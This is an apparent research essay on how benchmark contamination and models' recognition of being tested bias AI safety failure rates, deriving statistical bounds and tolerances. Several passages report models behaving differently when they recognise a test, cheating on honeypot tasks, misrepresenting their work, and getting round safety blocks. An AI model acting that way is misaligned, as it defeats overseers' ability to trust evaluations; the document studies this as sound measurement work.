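Refusal tests are sensitive to wording. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that rewording the prompts raised average failure rates from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Leakage could explain this, but so could a test that covers only one style of request. If a model has learned to refuse requests written in the benchmark's usual style, it will refuse both the published prompts and fresh ones in that style, so no item is contaminated and ε is zero. The 4% is then an accurate failure rate for requests in that style, but not for harmful requests in general. New prompts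 in the old style would separate the two explanations. If the model refuses them as often as the published ones, then having seen the published ones made no difference.

### How often models recognise a test

To find out whether a model recognises a test, testers can search its answers and reasoning for remarks about being tested, or show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate of spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on recognition, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and treats the ability to identify tests on request as closer to an upper bound. Anthropic has likewise described test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

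The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both methods in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. It had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, gave them chances to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. These counts include passing and hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so its zero is more like missing data than a measured rate.

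The results also depend on which versions of a conversation are counted. Another model played the user in these scenarios and could rewind the conversation, which it often did after the tested model refused or expressed suspicion. Counting only the last version of each conversation therefore disproportionately excludes versions in which the model was suspicious, as in subtractive contamination. AISI avoided this by reporting separate figures for the last version, any version and the average over all versions.

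When AISI asked models directly to tell simulated sessions from real ones, they did badly on ordinary coding tasks. Given one of each, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. They were much better at spotting the sabotage scenarios, often because the task seemed unusually high-stakes. AISI points out that this suspicion need not invalidate a test, because if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. By the definition used here, such an item is not contaminated. This argument applies only to tasks that models actually meet in real use.

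In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation arose from a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that Opus 4.6 gave a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one about 89% of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

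An AUROC of 0.89 cannot be used as an estimate of ε, because it is not the share of items that the model recognised. The models' scores are not much better as estimates, because models also suspect real conversations of being tests. Three leading models gave test transcripts from a group of benchmarks an average score above 0.83, but in a side experiment with two questions, six models gave real coding conversations an average of about 0.5. Asking the models may have raised these scores. But if models are nearly as suspicious in everyday use, any caution that comes with suspicion is partly present there too, and the bias in a safety score is smaller than 0.83 would suggest. Li and colleagues also found that which model had produced a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, so the choice of comparison material affects the result.

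Automated audits seem easier to spot. In an audit, one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer tools while the model under test responds. Ahlqvist and colleagues paired audit transcripts with real conversations and asked the tested model which was more realistic. It would pick a perfect imitation half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the audit 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. When the auditing model revised each of its moves using the tested model's criticism, the figures rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%, in the same order.

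The newest figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that 43% of audit transcripts were flagged for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 puts such awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models did.

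### Recognition without a change in behaviour

The main objection to treating these shares as ε is that a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI makes a similar point about metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. It considers metagaming harmless in itself, although a model needs it to evade monitoring. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations".

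Anthropic's scoring rule partly answers the objection because it requires a link to a choice, but that choice may not be the one that decides whether the answer was safe. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and without these readers cannot tell whether the 43% made Mythos 5.2 look safer, less safe or about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions readers rather than correcting its results: an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test awareness.

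Making a test more realistic does not cleanly measure the effect of models recognising that they are being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues' revised audits drew more worrying behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as expected if recognition had been suppressing it, but less from GPT-5.5. The revisions also made the audits subtler by placing harmful requests within routine work, so the different kind of test could explain the change in behaviour, as with Young's new prompts.

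A cleaner test keeps the task fixed and changes only what the model knows. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested differs from the model recognising this unprompted. Still, the experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlation Zhuang and Aranguri found between suspicion and refusal.

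According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the two sets of figures can be combined for a rough sense of scale. The bias is ε(h − f), where f is now the failure rate on items the model takes for real and h is the rate on the same items once it recognises a test. For version 5.2, which recognised 43% of items, the bias is 0.43 × (7% − 34%), or about −12 percentage points. For version 5.1, which recognised 35%, it is 0.35 × (53% − 57%), or about −1.4 points. Neither result is an estimate for any actual test, because the recognised shares come from audits and the cheating rates from a single trap. The eightfold difference comes almost entirely from how the two versions respond to recognising a test, since the recognised shares are similar.

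## Bounds on a failure rate when part of the test is contaminated

A tester who cannot tell which items are contaminated can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the clean failure rate, using only the observed rate q and an assumed upper limit on ε. Horowitz and Manski, whose bias equation we used earlier, set out the method in a 1992 working paper and published it in Econometrica as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). They call random contamination "contaminated sampling" and chosen contamination "corrupted sampling".

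### Deriving the bounds

As before, g is the failure rate on the uncontaminated items and h is the failure rate that the contaminated items show. The observed rate mixes the two:

q = (1 − ε)g + εh

The tester knows q and assumes a value for ε. Solving for g gives

g = (q − εh) / (1 − ε)

The only unknown on the right is h, which lies between 0 and 1. If h = 0, every contaminated item passed, all the observed failures came from clean items, and g is as high as it can be, q/(1 − ε). If h = 1, every contaminated item failed, and g is as low as it can be, (q − ε)/(1 − ε). Under random contamination the uncontaminated items are a fair sample of the whole test, so p equals g and

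(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε)

Under chosen contamination f, the contaminated items' clean failure rate, is unknown as well. The earlier bias equation, q − p = ε(h − f), rearranges to

p = q − εh + εf

This is highest when the contaminated items all passed but would all have failed (h = 0, f = 1), and lowest in the opposite case. Therefore

q − ε ≤ p ≤ q + ε

A negative lower bound becomes 0 and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. Both intervals widen as ε grows. A tester who knows only that ε is at most 5% can therefore put 5% into the formulas, and the resulting intervals will also hold for any smaller ε.

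### Different models with the same results

A bound can be correct and still be wider than necessary. Horowitz and Manski prove that these bounds are tight, which means that every rate inside them could be the true one, given only q and ε. For random contamination, their proof picks any candidate rate p₀ in the interval and solves the mixture equation for the h that would go with it:

h = ( q − (1 − ε)p₀ ) / ε

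The answer is between 0 and 1 whenever p₀ lies within the bounds, so some possible set of contaminated items makes p₀ consistent with the observed rate.

Suppose the observed failure rate q is 1% and the contaminated share ε is 5%. One model might fail 1.05% of clean items and pass every contaminated one, so the chance that a randomly drawn item shows a failure is 0.95 × 1.05%, or about 1%. Another might never fail a clean item but show a failure on 20% of contaminated ones, which gives 0.05 × 20%, also 1%. Even over a million items, the two models' results would have the same distribution.

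Under chosen contamination, models with different clean failure rates can get the same result on every item. Suppose one model would fail 120 of the 2,000 requests in the running example if they were all fresh, but its developer has trained it to refuse 100 of those 120. A second model would fail only the other 20, and the 100 requests that leaked to its developer were ones it would have refused anyway. Both models now fail the same 20 requests and pass the other 1,980, although their clean failure rates are 6% and 1%. The rates in between are also possible, depending on how many of the 100 contaminated items hide failures. A third model that would never fail could get the same results if the judge mistook its safe answers to those 20 requests for failures.

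### Five per cent contamination on the running benchmark

On the running benchmark, ε = 5% means that 100 of the 2,000 items are contaminated. If all 100 pass, the clean failure rate is at most 1.05% under random contamination but can be as high as 6% under chosen contamination.

Both upper bounds include the 20 observed failures, all of which came from the 1,900 uncontaminated items. They differ in how many failures they add for the 100 contaminated items, which the model passed. If contamination is random, those 100 items resemble the rest, so the model would have failed about one of them without contamination, for a total of 21. If contamination is chosen, the low failure rate on the other 1,900 items is no evidence about the 100, and the model might have failed all of them, for a total of 120.

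The table shows how the bounds depend on the observed rate when ε is 5%. It ignores sampling error.

| Observed rate q | Random contamination | Chosen contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5% |
| 1% | 0% to 1.05% | 0% to 6% |
| 10% | 5.26% to 10.53% | 5% to 15% |
| 50% | 47.37% to 52.63% | 45% to 55% |

When the observed failure rate q is 50%, the upper bound for chosen contamination is about twice as far above q as the upper bound for random contamination. When q is 1%, it is 95 times as far above. In general the ratio is (1 − ε)/q, so the choice between these two contamination assumptions matters most for the AI models that look safest.

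This may be why the choice seems to matter less in economics. Horowitz and Manski applied their bounds to US household incomes for 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in estimates where households refused an interview or left out part of their income, which affected at most 12.1% of households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. Treating the filled-in incomes as contaminated gives bounds of 44.8% to 58.6% if the contamination is random and 39.4% to 63.6% if it is chosen. The second interval is less than twice as wide as the first.

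Choosing the wrong contamination model can produce a false guarantee. In the leak described at the start, ε was 2%, q was 1% and the true failure rate p was 3%. The bounds for chosen contamination run from 0% to 3% and just include p, but the bounds for random contamination stop at 1.02% and exclude it.

Some testers know which results are bad, or know how many are missing. Survey statisticians often have missing results because many people do not respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024) give the range for election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. If a share ε of the population would not respond and a share m of respondents favour a candidate, true support lies between (1 − ε)m and (1 − ε)m + ε. This interval has width ε, half the width under chosen contamination, because the bad results are no longer mixed in with the good ones. For a safety test with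 5% of its results missing and a 1% failure rate on the rest, the range is 0.95% to 5.95%. Knowing which results are bad or how many are missing therefore raises the lower bound from zero but barely changes the upper bound.

### The identification breakdown point

Horowitz and Manski define the identification breakdown point as the largest ε that the data can tolerate before one of the bounds reaches the edge of the possible range. For a failure rate it is

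min( q, 1 − q )

The identification breakdown point is the same for both kinds of contamination, because both lower bounds reach 0 when ε equals q and both upper bounds reach 1 when ε equals 1 − q. It is therefore 1% for the running benchmark.

This matches the breakdown point of a plain failure rate given earlier, but the reasoning is reversed. Robust statisticians usually take the clean distribution as fixed and ask, before collecting data, how far contamination could move an estimate. Horowitz and Manski start from the observed results and ask which clean distributions could have produced them. If a model fails 60 of 2,000 clean items, an adversary must alter 3% of the items to produce a perfect score. If a tester has seen only 20 failures among the 2,000 items, the model could have a failure rate of zero on clean items once ε reaches 1%.

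When a quantity has no limit, what we can say about its mean depends on whether we ask before or after the test. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that although the mean is a textbook non-robust estimator, Horowitz and Manski can bound it under random contamination for any ε below 100%. Suppose the times recorded by the five testers who timed their attacks on a model (11, 12, 14, 15 and a mistyped 1,800 minutes) stand for a whole population. Before the test, one bad value in five could move the mean any distance. Afterwards, the clean mean must lie between the average of the four lowest values, 13 minutes, and the average of the four highest, about 460. Under chosen contamination the missing true time could be anything, so a bound exists only if times have a known limit, as verdicts always do. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) imposes a similar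 condition when it extends the result to more complicated outcomes.

On a test with few failures, a breakdown point of 1% concerns the lower bound. At ε = 1%, the tester can no longer show that the model ever fails. But most safety claims are that failures are rare, and these depend on the upper bound, which stays below 100% until ε reaches 99%. At ε = 5%, well past the breakdown point, the results still rule out a clean failure rate above 6%.

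The lower bound matters to someone who accuses a model of being unsafe, such as a regulator or a rival, and it is easier to improve than the upper bound. The running benchmark has only 20 failing answers, so an accuser can check the judge's verdict on each one. Reading the 1,980 passing answers will catch judging errors but not leaks, because a refusal learned from a leaked item looks like any other refusal.

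### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far treat q as known exactly. Horowitz and Manski left confidence intervals aside in the working paper. A simple way to account for sampling error is to replace q with the ends of its confidence interval. For the running benchmark, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.65% to 1.54%. With ε = 5%, the upper limit becomes 1.54%/0.95 = 1.62% under random contamination and 1.54% + 5% = 6.54% under chosen contamination. Both lower limits stay at zero.

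That method for chosen contamination assumes that 5% of all the requests the tester might have drawn are contaminated. The adversary described earlier is more powerful because it sees the 2,000 results and then alters exactly 100 of them. In that case the clean results could contain 120 failures, and the tester needs a confidence interval around 120/2,000, which has an upper end of 7.13%. This limit is higher because the number of hidden failures in the sample is now also subject to chance. The table gives the upper limits for larger tests with the same q and ε.

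| Items | Random | Chosen, 5% of all possible requests | Chosen, 5% of the items drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.62% | 6.54% | 7.13% |
| 20,000 | 1.21% | 6.15% | 6.34% |
| 200,000 | 1.10% | 6.04% | 6.10% |
| Unlimited | 1.05% | 6.00% | 6.00% |

At 2,000 items, sampling error is a much larger problem than random contamination, so a bigger test is worth the money. If the contamination is chosen, a hundredfold increase in items reduces the uncertainty by about half a point, or one point against the stronger adversary, and leaves five points.

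When a model has no observed failures (q = 0), the bounds for random contamination are 0% to 0% at any ε below 100%, even if almost no items are clean. These bounds ignore sampling error, which is reasonable only with unlimited items, since even a small clean share would then contain unlimited items. With a finite test, the upper bound has to allow for sampling error. For the election test, with no failures in 300 requests, the Wilson upper limit of 1.26% rises under random contamination to 1.33% at ε = 5% and to 12.6% at ε = 90%. Under chosen contamination, it rises to 6.26% at ε = 5%.

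Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that adding the usual margin to both ends makes the interval slightly wider than necessary. That interval covers the whole range between the bounds 95% of the time, but a tester normally wants to cover only the true rate. If the bounds are far apart, the true rate can be near only one of them, so the tester can allow the full 5% risk of error at each end. This replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 1.645, which lowers the 6.54% limit on the running benchmark to 6.44%.

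The shortcut fails when ε is close to zero, because the true rate is then near both ends at once and a nominal 95% interval may catch it only about 90% of the time. For such cases Imbens and Manski use a multiplier C between the two values, which solves

Φ( C + w/s ) − Φ( −C ) = 0.95

Here w is the distance between the bounds, s is the standard error at each end and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For random contamination of 0.1% on the running benchmark, w is 0.10 percentage points and s is 0.22 percentage points, so C is about 1.78. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later showed that their most general result tacitly requires an unusually precise estimate of w. A tester who assumes a value for ε avoids this problem if neither bound is cut off at 0 or 1, because w is then known to be 2ε for chosen contamination and ε/(1 − ε) for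 random contamination.

### Bounds or a single number

Horowitz and Manski offered their bounds as a replacement for robust point estimates. They argued mainly that the data do not determine p, however many items there are, so it is unclear what a single best estimate is supposed to achieve. For pass–fail results, the usual point estimate is q. It always lies inside the bounds, and an upper limit on ε alone can never refute the hypothesis that p = q, but the same results fit every other rate in the interval equally well.

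They were also not persuaded by the defence that a point estimate spares the researcher from taking a position on ε, because without a limit on ε nobody can say how biased the estimate might be. Once there is a limit, they argue, the estimate adds nothing to the bounds. In their view, robust statistics relies on such a limit anyway, since a breakdown point is useful only if the researcher has some idea whether the contaminated fraction is above or below it.

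Another reason to report bounds for safety scores is that a low q is near the bottom of the interval. If the range is 0% to 6%, a reader who sees only "1%" gets a figure close to the most favourable one the results allow.

The first difficulty is finding a value for ε. A 1986 textbook by Hampel and colleagues, which Horowitz and Manski quote, puts gross errors in routine data at 1–10%, but those data did not include benchmarks that developers could train on. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies the 1995 bounds to medical trials with pass–fail outcomes and takes the contamination rates from experts or from checks on past trials. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which derives similar bounds for the outputs of language models, also relies on separate validation studies for the error rates.

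Safety testers rarely have such studies yet, and Young's comparison of published and new prompts could not determine ε. Under chosen contamination the upper bound is q + ε, so each extra percentage point of assumed contamination raises the bound by one point. On a test with a 1% failure rate, most of the bound comes from the assumed contamination.

Recent theory suggests that using the results themselves to decide how wide the interval should be can make it much wider, even under random contamination. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study normally distributed measurements in which an unknown fraction have shifted averages. Earlier work had shown that not knowing the fraction does not slow the convergence of the best point estimate, but they prove that it does lengthen the confidence interval. If the noise level is also unknown,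 the length can shrink no faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it takes at least about 256 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) finds that under Huber's model an interval for a normal mean must be exponentially wider when ε is unknown. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that not knowing ε also makes the problem fundamentally harder for counts of successes.

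These methods rely on the known shape of clean data, but single pass–fail verdicts have no such shape. For example, 20 failures in 2,000 items are consistent with a clean failure rate of 50% if ε is 98% and every contaminated item passes. Without some limit on ε, the only safe interval for p covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

The second difficulty is that the bounds can be too wide. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when people fail to answer a survey. Manski (2026) says in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest make a similar complaint about Manski's own bounds for missing survey answers, although they find the approach appealing and easy to apply.

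Election polls show how wide these bounds can be. In mid-2024 the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered voters after calling more than 113,000, and reported a sampling margin of error of 2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski propose a "total margin of error" that allows for the people who did not respond favouring either candidate. At a response rate of about 1.4%, their formula gives a margin of about 49 points, which makes the poll almost uninformative.

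Manski would answer that a wide interval accurately reflects what the data can support. He argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less credible, and that people who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on weak ones. The second point is somewhat persuasive in AI safety, where a developer and a critic may dispute whether leaks favour hard items but could agree on a limit for ε. Their agreement helps only if the resulting interval is narrow enough to support a decision. A range of 0% to 6% would show that a model fails fewer than one request in ten, but not whether it fails fewer than one in fifty.

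If someone needs a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, because it has the smallest possible worst-case error. For the running benchmark with chosen contamination of 5%, the midpoint is 3% and can be wrong by at most three percentage points, while the observed 1% can be wrong by five. But the midpoint is a poor description of the model, because doubling ε to 10% raises it to 5.5% even when the observed failures stay the same.

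A more promising compromise is to vary the assumption that does the damage. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, call worst-case bounds "overly conservative" for most applied problems, since they allow patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. They let a share k of the missing records be as unfavourable as possible and assume that the rest resemble the observed ones. Applied to contaminated items that all pass, their formula gives an upper bound of

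p ≤ (1 − εk) × q/(1 − ε) + εk

This is the bound for random contamination when k = 0 and for chosen contamination when k = 1. For q = 1% and ε = 5%, the upper bounds are as follows.

| Share k of contaminated items that may all be hidden failures | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05% |
| 10% | 1.55% |
| 25% | 2.29% |
| 50% | 3.53% |
| 100% | 6.00% |

The tester and the reader can now debate a specific question, such as whether the model could previously have failed a quarter of the leaked requests.

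Kline and Santos's results suggest that the exercise can separate firm conclusions from weak ones. Weekly earnings were missing for about a quarter of the census records they examined. The conclusion that the financial return to schooling rose between 1980 and 1990 held under fairly large departures from random missingness, except among the lowest earners. Conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very fragile. They also checked a 1973 survey against tax records and found that people with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack valid survey answers. Earnings were therefore not missing at random in that survey, and contamination may not be random in a safety test either.

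Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, fix a claim and look for the weakest assumptions under which the data still support it. When two assumptions are in doubt, the answer is a curve that shows how far a researcher can relax one for a given relaxation of the other. A safety tester could draw such a curve for ε and k. Masten and Poirier argue that this avoids the complaint about wide bounds, because the result is the amount of error a claim can withstand. The tester still has to judge whether the real contamination is likely to be smaller than this amount.

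## How much contamination each kind of safety claim survives

A developer who claims that a model fails fewer than 1% of harmful requests needs only the upper bound on the clean failure rate to stay under 1%. The claim's contamination tolerance is therefore the ε at which that bound reaches 1%. The identification breakdown point is the tolerance of the claim that the clean rate is not at the very edge of its range. Masten and Poirier credit Stoye with pointing out that a breakdown point exists for any claim. They trace the idea to Cornfield and colleagues, who in 1959 worked out how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with a treatment to explain away its apparent effect.

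The tolerances below assume that the model passed every contaminated item. An item wrongly counted as a failure makes the model look worse than it is, so it cannot undermine a claim that the model is safe, except when the claim compares two models. If contamination exceeds the tolerance, the claim falls in what Masten and Poirier call the region of inconclusive evidence, where the data fit both the claim and its denial.

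### A failure rate below a threshold

Take the claim that the clean failure rate p is below some threshold t. Under chosen contamination the upper bound is q + ε, and under random contamination it is q/(1 − ε). Setting each equal to t and solving for ε gives

chosen: t − q
random: 1 − q/t

Suppose q is 0.1% and t is 1%. The tolerances are 0.9% and 90%. On a test of 2,000 items, q = 0.1% means two failures, and 18 hidden ones would bring the total to 20, which is exactly 1%. If contamination is random, 1,800 of the 2,000 items could be worthless. The two failures would then have come from the other 200, and 2/200 is also 1%. (Strictly, ε has to stay just under these values, since the claim is "below 1%".)

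The tolerance under chosen contamination, t − q, equals t times the tolerance under random contamination, 1 − q/t. For a 1% threshold, the two therefore differ by a factor of 100, whatever the model scored. No result can give a claim a tolerance above t when contamination is chosen. A perfect score on a million items gives "fewer than 1%" a tolerance of 1%, and safety work that lowers the observed rate from 0.1% to zero raises the tolerance by 0.1 percentage points.

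*PsychoSafe* found that 8.4% of the base prompts in SORRY-Bench had leaked. That is nine times what the claim can withstand under chosen contamination and less than a tenth of what it can withstand under random contamination.

Most real leaks presumably fall between the two models, and Kline and Santos's share k covers these intermediate cases. Solving their bound for ε, again with q = 0.1% and t = 1%, gives a breakdown frontier of the kind Masten and Poirier describe.

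| Share k of contaminated items that may all be hidden failures | Tolerance of "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0% (random) | 90% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 25% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 100% (chosen) | 0.9% |

With an 8.4% leak, the claim survives if k is at most about a tenth. At that limit, the leaked items would be roughly a hundred times as likely to fail as the others. A ratio that high seems unlikely for prompts that leaked through a shared public source, but not for prompts that entered training because an earlier model had failed them.

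Sampling error lowers all of these figures. For the running benchmark, the claim "below 2%" has tolerances of 1% and 50% if q is exact. Replacing q with the upper Wilson limit of 1.54% cuts them to 0.46% and 23%. The first figure drops to 0.35%, or seven items, against an adversary who alters items after the tester has drawn them. Masten and Poirier use one-sided limits for this kind of problem because only error in one direction can weaken the claim. A one-sided limit is 1.44% here, which raises the tolerances from 0.46% and 23% to 0.56% and 28%.

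### No failures found

"No failures were found" describes the test, so contamination can't make it false. But readers usually take it as a claim about the model, and it supports several such claims that tolerate very different amounts of contamination.

One safety claim is that the model never fails. Even if the test shows no failures (q = 0), the clean failure rate can be as high as the contaminated fraction ε under chosen contamination, so a single contaminated item leaves this claim unsupported. A weaker claim is that the failure rate is below t. With q = 0, and ignoring sampling error, this claim tolerates chosen contamination below t and any amount of random contamination short of 100%.

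Sampling error matters a lot because tests with perfect scores are often short. The election test that Claude Haiku 5.5 passed had 300 requests and an upper Wilson limit of 1.26%. It supports "below 2%" if no more than 0.74% of the requests are contaminated by choice, or 37% at random. It doesn't support "below 1%" even if every request is clean, because that claim requires a perfect score on at least 381 clean requests. The minimum rises to 765 if 0.5% of the requests are contaminated by choice or 50% at random, and no number is enough if contamination by choice may reach 1%.

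OpenAI reports failure rates of zero for GPT-6 Astra on several tests. In one test, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe, and Astra never tried to get round the block, whereas its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training finished, so these items could not have leaked into training. Astra may still have recognized the test, and some runs may have been misjudged. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting shortcuts in very hard hacking problems, and Astra attacked none of them. OpenAI warns that this test covers only two planted services and is "limited evidence about other tasks". That limit comes from the test's narrow scope and would remain even if ε were zero.

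A third perfect score came only after a repair. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its system-level biological classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The repair may well be general, and SecureBio's account does not suggest that OpenAI trained on the benchmark's requests. But when a developer repairs a model because it failed one test, the repair can improve results on that test more than it corrects the underlying fault. In that case, every item that the repair turned from a failure into a pass would be a candidate for chosen contamination, and since the early variant failed most items, ε could be close to 1. Testing the updated variant on new requests of the same kind,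 written after the repair, would show whether the repair is general.

### One model safer than another

Suppose model A fails 1% of the items and model B fails 3%, and only A's results are contaminated. This is a natural assumption if B is an older model that was finished before the test came out. B's rate then plays the part of the threshold, and the claim "A is safer than B" has tolerances of

chosen: q_B − q_A = 2%
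random: 1 − q_A/q_B ≈ 67%

If each model answered 2,000 requests and the two sets of verdicts are independent, sampling error brings these down to about 1.1% and 47%.

Comparisons tend to survive more contamination than claims about a low level, simply because the older model often fails a lot. But this relies on q_B being right, and it may be too high. Suppose contaminated items can also produce failures that B would not show on fresh cases. Under chosen contamination, A's clean rate may then be as high as 1% + ε and B's as low as 3% − ε, so the tolerance halves to 1%. Under random contamination the claim requires

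q_A/(1 − ε) < (q_B − ε)/(1 − ε)

and the tolerance is q_B − q_A, or 2%. It was 67% a moment ago. Random contamination was harmless only as long as it could not invent failures for B.

This can happen without any bad faith. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and its fixed jailbreak prompts were written by attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says older models should be expected to do badly on those prompts. A new model's lead on such a test partly reflects real improvement and partly reflects how the items were picked, and you can't tell how much comes from each by comparing the two models' rates alone.

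Developers also report ratios. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work at four times Astra's rate, and in a test with a missing search tool Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. If only Astra's results are contaminated, the ratio alone gives the tolerance of "Astra is more honest" under random contamination, which is 1 − 1/4 = 75% in the first test and 1 − 1/10 = 90% in the second. The ratio doesn't determine the tolerance under chosen contamination, which depends on the gap in percentage points. A fourfold difference could be 40% against 10%, with a tolerance of 30%, or 0.4% against 0.1%, with a tolerance of 0.3%.

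A claim with several parts tolerates only as much contamination as its weakest part, because the assumptions have to support all the parts at once, as Masten and Poirier note for their frontiers. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, without an added policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The claim that Astra is safer overall therefore tolerates 15.4% chosen contamination or 82% random contamination. Astra also did better on each of the seven types of outcome for which OpenAI gives rates, but the claim that it is safer on every type tolerates only 0.4% chosen contamination, because the rates for circumventing restrictions were 0.0% for Astra and 0.4% for Sol. The same claim tolerates 70% random contamination, and its weakest part in that case is data exfiltration, at 4.3% for Astra and 14.1% for Sol.

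### High percentiles and worst scores

Some tests grade how harmful an answer is instead of passing or failing it, and the highest grades are the interesting ones. In an invented example, a judge grades 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two get a 9, ten get a 7, 28 get a 6 and the rest score lower. The 99th percentile is the lowest grade that at most 20 answers exceed, which here is 6.

Horowitz and Manski derive tight bounds for quantiles as well as for rates. Let α be the quantile in question, so α = 0.99 for the 99th percentile. The clean α-quantile can be no higher than the observed quantile at

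chosen: α + ε
random: α + ε(1 − α)

With 0.5% chosen contamination, the upper bound on the clean 99th percentile is the observed 99.5th percentile, a grade of 7. At 1%, the bound is the highest observed grade, 9. Beyond 1%, it is 10, the top of the scale, so the results no longer limit the 99th percentile. Random contamination has to exceed 40% to raise the bound to 7, and it never raises the bound above 9.

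The 95th percentile tolerates 5% chosen contamination, the 99th tolerates 1% and the 99.9th only 0.1%. Testers can therefore tolerate less contamination when they want to describe rarer harms.

A specific claim about a percentile can have a lower tolerance than that, and it is equivalent to a threshold claim. "The 99th percentile is no higher than 7" means that at most 1% of answers score 8 or more. In the example, 0.1% do, so t = 1% and q = 0.1%, and the tolerances are again 0.9% and 90%.

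The worst score seen is the quantile at α = 1. As an upper limit, it tolerates no chosen contamination, because altering one item can hide a 10. Under random contamination, Horowitz and Manski's formula gives a tolerance of 100%, but it assumes that the whole distribution of observed results is known, and 2,000 draws are not enough to know a distribution's maximum. A kind of answer that occurs once in 10,000 requests has an 82% chance of not appearing in the test. That chance rises to 90% if half the items are contaminated and pass.

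If contamination can only make items pass, the worst observed score is a very reliable lower limit on how harmful the model's answers can be. A score of 9 must then be real, and the claim "this model can produce an answer as harmful as a 9" holds however many items are contaminated. A red team's discovery of a harmful answer and a developer's clean record are both claims about the maximum harm, but contamination that hides harm undermines only the developer's claim.

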